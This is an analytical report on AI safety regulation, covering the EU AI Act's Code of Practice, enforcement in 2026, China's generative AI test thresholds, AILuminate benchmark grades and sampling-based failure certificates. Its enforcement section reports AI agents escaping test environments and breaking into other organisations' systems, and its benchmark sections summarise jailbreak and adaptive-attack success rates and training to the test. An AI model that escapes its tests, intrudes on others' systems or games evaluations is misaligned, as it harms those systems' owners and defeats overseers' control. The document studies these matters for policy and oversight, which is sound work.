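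By the time a model goes on the market, the signatory must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In it, the signatory must justify the release, list the conditions under which the justification would fail, and include the relevant test results with at least five random examples from each evaluation. The signatory can release the model without waiting for the office to approve the report. If the office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim version with its justification and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, so a model could be in public use for three weeks before officials see the detailed results.

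### Taking cyber offence through the procedure

Suppose a provider has a new model that is good at hacking. The provider has to assess the risk of cyber offence because it is on the Code's compulsory list. The Code describes this risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". The provider imagines a small gang with ordinary skills using the model to break into hospital networks, and builds 50 test networks like those of hospitals.

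The provider's framework has three tiers (the numbers here are invented). A model that breaks into fewer than 10 of the 50 networks without help is in Tier 1 and needs no special safeguards. A model that breaks into 10 to 29 is in Tier 2 and needs a safety classifier. A model that breaks into 30 or more is in Tier 3, and the provider may offer it only to customers whose identity it has checked. As a safety margin, the provider treats a score of 9 as a 10. The new model breaks into 8 networks, so the provider puts it in Tier 1 and releases it without a classifier.

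An inspector could object to that margin on statistical grounds. Eight out of 50 is 16 percent, but if the test networks are a random sample of similar networks, the 95 percent upper bound on the model's success rate is about 27 percent, well above the 20 percent at which Tier 2 begins. The provider could show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below 20 percent only if the model had broken into five networks or fewer. The Code requires the margin to take uncertainty into account, but the provider could answer that the Code doesn't specify a confidence level.

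| Step | When an inspector could clearly say "fail" | What would remain a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | The provider left out cyber offence | Whether the hospital scenario is the right one |
| Setting tiers | The tiers are not measurable, or the model has already reached the highest | Whether ten networks is the right limit |
| Evaluating | No outside evaluator took part, and no exception applies | Whether 50 test networks are enough |
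| Safety margin | The provider used none | Whether one network is an "appropriate" margin |
| Safeguards | A Tier 2 model has no classifier | Whether a classifier is "sufficiently robust" |
| Release decision | The provider broke its own criteria | Whether the criteria were strict enough |
| Reporting | The report is missing or too late | Whether the justification is convincing |

A provider clearly fails only when it doesn't follow procedure or breaks its own promises, so, as in California, a company with a looser plan is harder to catch. A rival that set its Tier 2 limit at 25 networks would not need a classifier to release a model that broke into 12.

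The inspector could go further than California's attorney general, because the Code requires the tiers to be "appropriate" and the provider to justify them. The Commission could decide that a limit of 25 networks doesn't keep the risk acceptable, or that the provider hasn't mitigated the risk as Article 55 requires. The provider might then learn the Commission's limit only after releasing the model, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

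### "State of the art" as a legal standard

The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time. It defines the "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties, so a small group of regulated companies determines what best practice is, though researchers elsewhere can still advance the state of the art beyond it.

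A moving standard is useful in this field because it can become stricter without a new law. If somebody publishes a much better way of finding rare failures, a provider that keeps using last year's benchmark will eventually stop meeting its legal duty.

Providers can't be sure when a new testing method becomes compulsory. If a researcher publishes a stronger attack a week before a release, the provider can't tell whether it has to repeat a month of testing. The AI Office could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a dated list of accepted methods and accepting any evaluation that followed the list in force when testing began.

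In the rules on evaluation, though, the state of the art concerns how to measure a risk, not how much risk is acceptable. A provider could use the best methods available to establish that its guardrails fail on exactly 5 percent of dangerous requests and still need another rule to determine whether 5 percent is too high. Levy and Perl likewise criticize the Act for lacking such a threshold.

### Critics and drafters

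*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

That would help with only part of the problem. In the hacking example, officials who reran the test could confirm that the model broke into eight networks, but not that ten was a sensible limit. Critics of self-set limits therefore need two reforms, one to check the numbers companies report and another to restrict the limits they choose.

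The drafters had reasons for leaving the limits to providers. They describe how best to make these models safe as "an evolving challenge", and the Code recognizes alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. In a statement published with the chapter, they also mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, though they still consider the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

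They asked the Commission to review the text regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted about 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and a separate team to follow developments at the frontier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the chapter as a minimum standard of practice. That description fits the chapter's procedures but hardly fits its risk limits.

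The drafters' case was strong in July 2025, when officials had little evidence for setting common limits. It should weaken as the AI Office collects frameworks and reports from every signatory. If most signatories require a classifier once a model can break into 10 of 50 networks, the office could make that the minimum and ask any company with a looser limit to explain why. Companies might respond by loosening their limits together, but the office could compare the new limits with their earlier frameworks.

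### Why the harmonised standards are late

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, are writing standards for the Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. The standards concern high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and cover topics including risk management and human oversight. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* describes a process that includes a formal request from the Commission, drafting, a consultation and a vote, and notes that drafting is behind schedule.

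In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must then review each published standard before citing it. The EU has meanwhile postponed the rules these standards support to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

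Standards for general-purpose models are further off. The Act requires the Commission to request standards for all the high-risk requirements, but for general-purpose models only "as applicable" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying the start of this work to try out the Code first.

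Such a standard would also be harder to write. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission says that requirements for high-risk systems must take account of each system's "intended purpose", and it describes the standards as performance-based. For a program that looks for tumours in chest X-rays, the purpose determines most of the test, including which X-rays to use and what share of the tumours the program has to find. Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators have no such target for a general-purpose model. Guardrails are also harder to test because people who write jailbreaks adapt to them, whereas tumours don't change to avoid detection.

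A standard for cyber offence alone might be feasible, because the hazard is narrower. It could specify how to build the test networks, how many attempts the model gets and how to calculate the margin. The Commission or Parliament could set the limit separately. This division would also help because the committee works largely out of public view. In an inquiry into the process, the European Ombudsman noted the Commission's position that data protection and copyright prevent it from sharing JTC 21's minutes with the public. A committee can reasonably discuss the layout of a test network in private, but the public should be able to see who decided how much risk of an attack on a hospital is acceptable, and why.

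### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can request documents, run evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

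In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks having to stop using a system until someone proves it complies could hurt a company more than a single fine.

A panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, support the AI Office on technical matters, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Employees of AI companies can also report problems anonymously.

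The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of a model, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability.

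By autumn the office was focusing on the incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organizations' systems, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubted that the Act applied.

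Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who took a different view. The official said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. A court may have to decide how far the exemption for testing goes. If the experts are right, the Commission could penalize a company for weak guardrails in a finished product but not for losing control of a more dangerous model during a test.

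On November 6 the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. All the companies had answered the August requests, and her officials were studying the replies.

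The Code requires a signatory to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement, so an inspector needs only two dates to decide whether a report was late. But Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. A company that monitors its agents badly becomes aware later, so its deadline is also later. A legislator could fix this by starting the five days when a reasonably careful company would have noticed, although "reasonably careful" would bring back some of the vagueness that the deadline avoids.

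Hungary has proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier laboratories, UA.News reported on December 1 in *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The evaluators might notice an escaped agent before the company did, or at least before the press reported it.

The Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty when Hardwareluxx reported in October. In November Virkkunen told reporters, including one from ECO, that enforcement always begins with requests for information and that investigations could follow (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). If the Commission then tests a model itself, it will have to decide which results are unacceptable, and other providers will probably treat that decision as the pass mark.

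## Published pass marks: China's generative AI standard and the AILuminate grades

The European Commission has not yet said which test results it would find unacceptable. Since February 2024, China has published limits on how many bad answers a model may give. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has done the same since December 2024 with AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent.

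### The Chinese pass marks

TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, first published the numbers in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China (2025) issued a successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025, and kept the main numbers.

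| What the test measures | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software to check | At least 90 percent acceptable in both samples |
| Refusal of forbidden questions | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Refusal of permitted questions | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

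The company offering the service writes the questions itself and updates them every month. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from inciting people to subvert state power to promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, matter for services with stricter safety needs, such as medical information.

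The limit on refusing permitted questions caps false positives. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by refusing every question about politics.

The Chinese standard barely covers weapons. The 2024 version told companies to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but included no test for this, and the 2025 version omits the warning. Help with making nerve gas would presumably count as "other content prohibited by laws", a category for which the question bank needs only 50 questions.

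The 90 percent pass mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a filter that deletes bad answers afterwards doesn't count towards the score. Users of a filtered service should see fewer than one bad answer in ten, but the standard sets no pass mark for the service as a whole, so how many fewer is unknown.

The successor is slightly looser in places. The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended, not mandatory. The 2025 text includes the 90 percent rule among its requirements, but gives the refusal rates and sample sizes only in an appendix of reference methods. The 2024 version had companies take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 version lets each company choose the threshold.

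### From the test to registration

China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards on behalf of European standards bodies, explains that TC260-003 is the standard for this assessment. When a company registers its service with the authorities, it submits a report on how well it met the standard. It may run the tests itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs them itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legal affairs must sign the report.

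Missing a pass mark does not automatically end the application, at least under the 2024 text. The company explains the failure and describes how it plans to meet the requirement, and the report's overall conclusion changes from "fully met" to "partially met". Neither version requires officials to reject a service that scores 89 percent or to accept one that scores 91, so officials decide how to act on the score. CSET, which translated both versions, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because its AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

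### How often the 90 percent rule gives the wrong verdict

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 89 percent of all questions like those in the bank. It should fail, but a random sample of 1,000 questions may happen to be easy. The number of acceptable answers will average 890, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 9.9. The passing score of 900 is about one standard deviation above that average, so the model passes about one time in six. A model with a true rate of 91 percent averages 910 and fails about one time in eight.

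The table gives the chance of passing under this rule and two alternatives. All the figures assume independent questions and perfect graders.

| True share of acceptable answers | 900 of 1,000 needed | 916 of 1,000 needed | 2,251 of 2,500 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 percent | 3 percent | Under 1 percent | Under 1 percent |
| 89 percent | 17 percent | Under 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 90 percent | 53 percent | 5 percent | 49 percent |
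| 91 percent | 88 percent | 27 percent | 95 percent |
| 92 percent | 99 percent | 70 percent | Over 99 percent |

A regulator that mainly wants to keep bad models out can raise the required score to 916 without adding questions. A model that only just deserves to fail then passes no more than 5 percent of the time. But a model with a true rate of 91 percent now fails almost three times in four, and a developer needs a true rate of about 93 percent to be fairly confident of passing.

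To control both errors, the rule has to set two rates, one at which a model should almost always pass and a lower one at which it should almost always fail. It also has to limit how often each error may occur. If the rates are 91 and 89 percent and each error may occur 5 percent of the time, the test needs about 2,500 questions, more than the smallest permitted bank contains. Halving the gap between the rates would require about four times as many questions. Models between the two rates will still pass or fail partly by chance, but the regulator has decided in advance to accept either result for them.

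The Chinese test has a second sample, which software checks, and the model has to pass both. If the samples were independent, a model at 89 percent would pass both about one time in 35, and one at 91 percent would fail at least one of them nearly one time in four. The real figures probably lie between these and the figures for a single sample, since two samples of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 will share about 500 questions. The second sample doesn't make the test stricter if a company can draw fresh samples until it passes, and neither version limits the number of attempts.

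The refusal tests use only 300 questions, so their results are less precise. A model whose true refusal rate on forbidden questions is 93 percent would reach the 95 percent pass mark in about one test in ten.

These calculations, like the standard, treat every bad answer alike, so an insult about an occupation counts as much as encouragement to commit a terrorist attack. Suppose a company builds the smallest permitted question banks, with 50 questions on promoting terrorism among the 2,000 and 20 among the 500 forbidden ones. A model that got all of these wrong and everything else right would score about 97.5 percent on the first test and 96 percent on the second, and would normally pass both. A separate pass mark for each risk would catch this model, but the banks would also need to grow, because even a perfect score on 50 questions shows only that the failure rate is probably below 6 percent.

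### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0 of the benchmark, which MLCommons developed with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. It covers 12 categories of hazard:

- physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons;
- nonphysical: nonviolent crimes (including hacking), intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy;
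- dependent on context: sexual content and specialized advice, such as legal or medical advice without a disclaimer.

Contractors wrote 24,000 prompts, which MLCommons divided at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can get the practice set, and anyone can download a tenth of it, although the MLCommons website describes the whole practice set as public. The official set is secret, and MLCommons holds further prompts in reserve in case models start to do suspiciously well on the old ones.

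The prompts imitate two kinds of user. One asks for something harmful directly, and the other tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Neither is an expert who studies each refusal and adapts. Each test consists of one prompt and one answer.

Several language models judge the answers together. To train them, MLCommons had three people rate each answer in a sample and took the majority view. MLCommons keeps the make-up of the group secret because a developer with a copy of these models could install them as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe model.

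The guide for scoring answers is public and fairly specific. A model may repeat common knowledge, as a search engine would, but may not assemble available information into a plan for a crime. A legislator could use that distinction to define "help" with a weapon, since a chatbot can do harm by organizing facts that are already public.

### Relative and absolute grades

The share of answers that violate the guide determines the grade.

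| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 percent |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

Only the Excellent grade has an absolute limit. For the other grades, MLCommons takes the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. The reasoning is that other developers should be able to match the safety of a small, freely available model.

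A relative grade becomes stricter as models improve, without anyone amending a rule, but a product's grade can also change when the product has not. Suppose 2 percent of a model's answers violate the guide and the reference rate is 4 percent, which makes the model Very Good. If two safer small models come out and the reference rate falls to 1 percent, the same model is only Fair. That is reasonable in a buyer's guide, but in a law it could make a company's product illegal because of what two other companies had released.

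Grades depend heavily on the choice of reference. In the English results for version 1.0, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives a Very Good to Gemma 2 9B, which is small enough to be a reference model. Gemma must therefore have had at most half as many violations as the second-best small model, whose score became the reference. If MLCommons had used Gemma's score instead, a system that matched the current reference would have dropped from Good to Fair or lower.

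Grading errors affect the two kinds of grade differently. Ghosh and colleagues designed the jury to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless answers. They argue that this matters less for relative grades, because the jury judges the reference models just as strictly. That is partly right, but false alarms also make systems look more alike. If the jury wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless answers, a model with a true violation rate of 0.5 percent scores about 2.5 percent, and a reference with a true rate of 2 percent scores about 4 percent. The model then appears to have more than 60 percent of the reference's violations instead of a quarter, so it gets Good instead of Very Good. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty in a result can span several grades.

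An absolute limit of 0.1 percent has no such protection, so false alarms alone could keep a perfectly safe model from being graded Excellent. The limit is also too fine for grading individual hazard categories, because each has 1,000 prompts and 0.1 percent of that is a single answer. A model that violates at twice the permitted rate would still give one violating answer or none about 40 percent of the time.

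AILuminate's score counts only harmful answers, so a chatbot that refused every request would be graded Excellent. China's standard addresses this by limiting refusals of permitted questions, and AILuminate would need a similar rule before a regulator could use its grades as a pass mark.

### Results with and without jailbreaks

No system reached Excellent on version 1.0. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got Very Good and OpenAI's GPT-4o got Good, but both are 2024 models, so their grades are weak evidence about current models. MLCommons added a French version in February 2025 (MLCommons, 2025). In May, it announced grades for more models, a trial of a Chinese version and plans for a Hindi benchmark (MLCommons, 2025).

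The results are much worse when someone attacks the models. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* tested 39 unnamed systems with ordinary prompts and then with jailbreaks. Under attack, 29 systems dropped one grade, six dropped two and four kept their grades, and none scored above Good.

"Good" is a generous grade. The boundaries on the published scale imply that the reference system gave violating answers about 15 percent of the time, so a system could violate the guide in up to 23 percent of its answers and still be graded Good. The false alarms inflate these percentages, but a reader who saw only the grade would be unlikely to guess that it could allow so many violations.

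The jailbreak benchmark is a draft that mainly covers open-weight models. In its FAQ, MLCommons describes the error rates of the benchmark's graders as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". It had planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but its website still listed version 0.5 in June.

Even a finished version might underestimate a determined attacker. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval repeatedly adjusted its prompts to suit the model it was attacking. The prompts' success rate rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often worked less well on others, so using the same list of jailbreaks for every model may miss the ones most effective against each.

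### Use by regulators and standards bodies

MLCommons lists policymakers and standards bodies among AILuminate's intended users, but no regulator appears to require a grade before a model can be sold. The nearest equivalent so far is a private program, the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February 2026 with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It is meant to connect general standards and policies with measured performance.

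MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* also suggests using the jailbreak results in a Statement of Applicability, a document in which a company seeking certification of its management system lists and justifies the controls it has chosen. Each company would set its own target for resisting attacks, make changes and retest. This would add measurements to a management-based rule, although the company would still choose the pass mark.

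### Training for the test

The 2025 text of China's standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. It doesn't require these questions to differ from those in the assessment, which the company also writes. If a company trained its model on all 2,000 questions, its score would mainly show that the training had worked. Two companies with different question banks can also both report 95 percent even if one model is less safe than the other.

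AILuminate's secret prompts offer better protection, and using the same prompts for everyone makes the grades comparable. But the practice and official prompts come from the same pool, and contractors wrote some of them as variations on shared templates. A developer could train on the practice prompts and improve its official grade without making the model much safer against requests in another style. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which scores benchmarks for flaws that could create a false sense of safety, notes that more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on such flaws in an earlier version before AILuminate 1.0 came out. That work makes AILuminate a more trustworthy measure of ordinary chatbot behaviour than a company's own question bank.

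Neither scheme measures rare catastrophic misuse. If a model safely answered all 1,000 official prompts in AILuminate's indiscriminate weapons category, and the graders made no mistakes, its failure rate on such prompts would probably be below 0.3 percent. But these prompts imitate people who ask once and know little about jailbreaks, while somebody trying to build a weapon might spend weeks rephrasing refused requests. A good grade from AILuminate, or a score of 99 percent on the Chinese test, would not have settled the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5.

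### The case for a modest floor

MLCommons president Peter Mattson defends his benchmark as a starting point. In insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), he said that companies are building AI into their products with "no standardized way of evaluating product safety". In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), he argued for defining clear metrics first and then making progress on them, a view that favors a modest standard anyone can measure over an ideal one that can't be measured.

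He has a point, particularly about bad models. A chatbot that gives harmful answers to one in ten plain requests will almost certainly do worse against skilled attackers, so failing an easy test is strong evidence that a model is unsafe. A developer can also run such a test cheaply and knows beforehand what result it needs, which Anthropic did not know in June 2026.

Passing an easy test is much weaker evidence. A frontier developer with several layers of guardrails will probably clear a 90 percent mark easily, and officials or customers may then treat the model as safe in general. Legislators could reduce this risk by using the pass mark only to reject models. Skilled attackers would still have to test any model that passed on weapons and cyberattacks, under a separate and much stricter limit.

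A floor should also rise as developers improve. The thresholds for AILuminate's relative grades do so automatically. China's regulators would have to raise the 90 percent mark themselves, and they left it unchanged when they revised the standard in 2025. They may know from the reports they receive whether most services score 91 percent or 99.9 percent. But the standard doesn't require companies to publish their scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the mark keeps any model off the market.

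## Proposals for a mathematical certificate

A score on China's test or a grade from AILuminate describes how a model did on one set of questions. Some researchers want a stronger guarantee, a certificate that a system fails no more often than a stated rate or that it can't fail in a stated way. The main proposal of the first kind is modeled on aviation, where aircraft designers already work to a numerical limit on catastrophic failures.

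### One failure in a billion flight hours

Levy and Perl trace the limit to ARP 4754, a guideline for developing aircraft systems. Designers list everything an aircraft has to do, work out how serious each failure would be, and set a maximum failure rate to match. For a critical function such as flight control, the maximum is one failure in a billion hours.

Engineers can check mechanical parts against this limit by calculation, because they know how often the parts break. If an aircraft has two pumps that fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

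Software can fail because of bugs, but it doesn't wear out like a pump. Rushby explains in *Aircraft Software Certification* that a bug causes a failure whenever the software meets the conditions that trigger it, so the only element of chance is whether those conditions arise. Software therefore has a failure rate in principle, but according to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* (2022), there is no agreed way to calculate the failure rate of design errors.

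Aviation regulators therefore look at how companies develop the software. The main guidance, DO-178, is much closer to a management-based rule than to a pass mark. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 20-115D* describes its contents as objectives for each development process, activities that meet those objectives, and evidence that the developer has met them. An inspector can check all of this, but nobody measures whether the finished program fails less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli showed that testing could not establish this in any practical time.

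Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft is known to have crashed because of software certified under DO-178. Their source, Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), predates the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In both, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The software largely behaved as its requirements specified, so people can reasonably disagree about whether it failed, but a careful development process is little help when the requirement is wrong.

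The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts some aircraft emergency escape equipment from the agency's usual probability analysis, because so many different events can lead to an evacuation that the agency could not define suitable scenarios. It accepts particular design features or specific reliability tests instead. People use a general-purpose chatbot in far more varied situations than an escape slide, so a regulator who follows the aviation model closely might not require a failure probability for chatbots.

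### A certificate based on sampling

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed requiring a measured failure rate for AI, which aviation does not require for its own software. In the first stage, an authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the input domain. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which a society accepts although some drivers who obey it will still crash. In the second stage, a tester samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

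This would give a much clearer result than the plans that California and the EU require. Another tester could confirm or overturn the certificate by repeating the measurement against the same limit and input domain, without needing the model's weights. The developer would have to repeat the test after any material update.

The tool for the second stage is RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), which Levy helped to develop. It works on classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into fixed categories and give each category a score. For a network that recognizes pedestrians, the steps are as follows:

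1. Take a photo that the network classifies correctly and make, say, 1,000 copies, each with small random changes that stay within the agreed limit.
2. Run the copies through the network and record the highest score it gives to any wrong category, such as "lamp post".
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula, the Box-Cox transformation, and check again.
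4. Use the mean and standard deviation to calculate how often a wrong category would score high enough to count as a failure.

Suppose the wrong scores from 1,000 copies average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and a failure means a wrong score above 0.50. That threshold is five standard deviations above the mean, and a normal distribution exceeds it about once in 3.5 million draws. The tester has therefore estimated a failure rate far below 0.3 percent, the limit that the zero-failure formula would support with the same number of copies.

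All of that extra precision comes from assuming a bell curve. The check in the third step can show that the scores look normal near the middle, but 1,000 copies provide almost no data five standard deviations out, where the failures are. Suppose one random change in 100,000 makes the network fail completely. The tester would have only a 1 percent chance of seeing this in 1,000 copies, and the true failure rate would be about 35 times the estimate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the tester would then certify an unsafe system.

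Testing one photo gives little information about a whole system, so a second tool, *gRoMA* (2023), draws many inputs from one category, runs RoMA on each and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

As Levy and Perl describe it, gRoMA uses only inputs that the network already classifies correctly. A network that misses one pedestrian in 50 in clear photos would not be penalized for those mistakes. A regulator would need a separate limit for ordinary errors, or the certificate could cover a system that often fails without any disturbance.

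### The comparison with exact counts

Levy and Perl support RoMA by comparing it with an exact method on the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks. They report that RoMA's estimates differed from the exact counts by less than 1 percent, and that RoMA took under 16 minutes while the exact method took hours.

The original experiment provides weaker support than that. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) used an algorithm called Exact Count, which keeps dividing the range of possible inputs into smaller regions until each one is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It finished on six small artificial networks, but the experimenters stopped all five ACAS Xu runs unfinished after 24 hours, so RoMA's figures for those networks can't be compared with exact ones.

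| Network | Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Time for exact count | Time for RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 20.88 percent | 20.76 percent | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Model_2_56 | 55.44 percent | 54.44 percent | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Model_2_68 | 68.20 percent | 67.94 percent | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Model_5_09 | 10.60 percent | 9.64 percent | 44 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Model_5_50 | 50.33 percent | 50.48 percent | 62 minutes | 8 minutes |
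| Model_5_95 | 95.35 percent | 95.41 percent | 59 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Five ACAS Xu runs | Unknown | 0.8 to 2.8 percent | Over 24 hours | 10 to 15 minutes |

The estimates are close, but the networks fail between 10 and 95 percent of the time. An error of one percentage point hardly matters at those rates, but it would be 10 million times a limit of one in a billion. Even if a regulator had set the limit at 10 percent, RoMA would have wrongly passed Model_5_09, which fails 10.6 percent of the time.

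### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an emergency braking system that uses a camera to detect pedestrians. They adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among three kinds of disturbance: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise in the sensor. Each gets a weight for how often the car meets it. With invented numbers, the budget might look like this:

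| Disturbance | Share of driving time | Failure rate allowed while it lasts | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5 percent | 10 in a billion | 0.5 in a billion |
| Scratches | 1 percent | 20 in a billion | 0.2 in a billion |
| Sensor noise | 100 percent | 0.2 in a billion | 0.2 in a billion |
| Total | | | 0.9 in a billion |

The budget is a good idea because it gives engineers a separate target for each problem. If the camera fails too often in glare, they know what to retrain it on.

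But the example contains no measurements. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and leave a full trial on a real system to future work, so their claim that it validates the method "under industrially realistic conditions" is too strong. They also write that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. For 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photos, even if the measured failure rate is zero. At a billion photos a second, that would take 73 years. The zero-failure formula requires 4.6 billion trials for the same limit, because it uses the fact that each trial either passes or fails.

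The units also need converting, because the limit is a rate per hour of driving and the sampling measures a probability per photo. A camera that takes 30 photos a second takes 108,000 an hour.

Even a perfect measurement would cover only the disturbances on the list. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a December 2025 recall of Waymo's driverless cars over software that could let them pass stopped school buses. A car could have an excellent certificate for glare, scratches and noise and still have this fault.

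### Language models and deliberate attacks

RoMA is harder to use on text than on photos. Levy and colleagues tried it on two versions of BERT, a 110-million-parameter model, which they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They varied 1,821 sentences by replacing words with similar ones. The scores followed a normal distribution for 82 percent of the sentences in one version and 75 percent in the other, so the guarantee did not hold for the rest.

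With spelling mistakes instead, the scores were not normally distributed even after rescaling. There were few enough possible misspellings to test every one, and RoMA's estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of the true figures. This is encouraging, but a regulator can't rely on it, because with most systems nobody can test every possibility to check the estimate.

Levy and Perl suggest that when the scores aren't normally distributed, the tester could switch to a nearby input domain where they are, for example from spelling mistakes to synonyms, and note in the certificate what it leaves out. But the authority is supposed to choose the domain based on how people will use the system. If the tester changes it to suit the statistics, the developer gets a certificate that covers synonyms but not the spelling mistakes its customers make.

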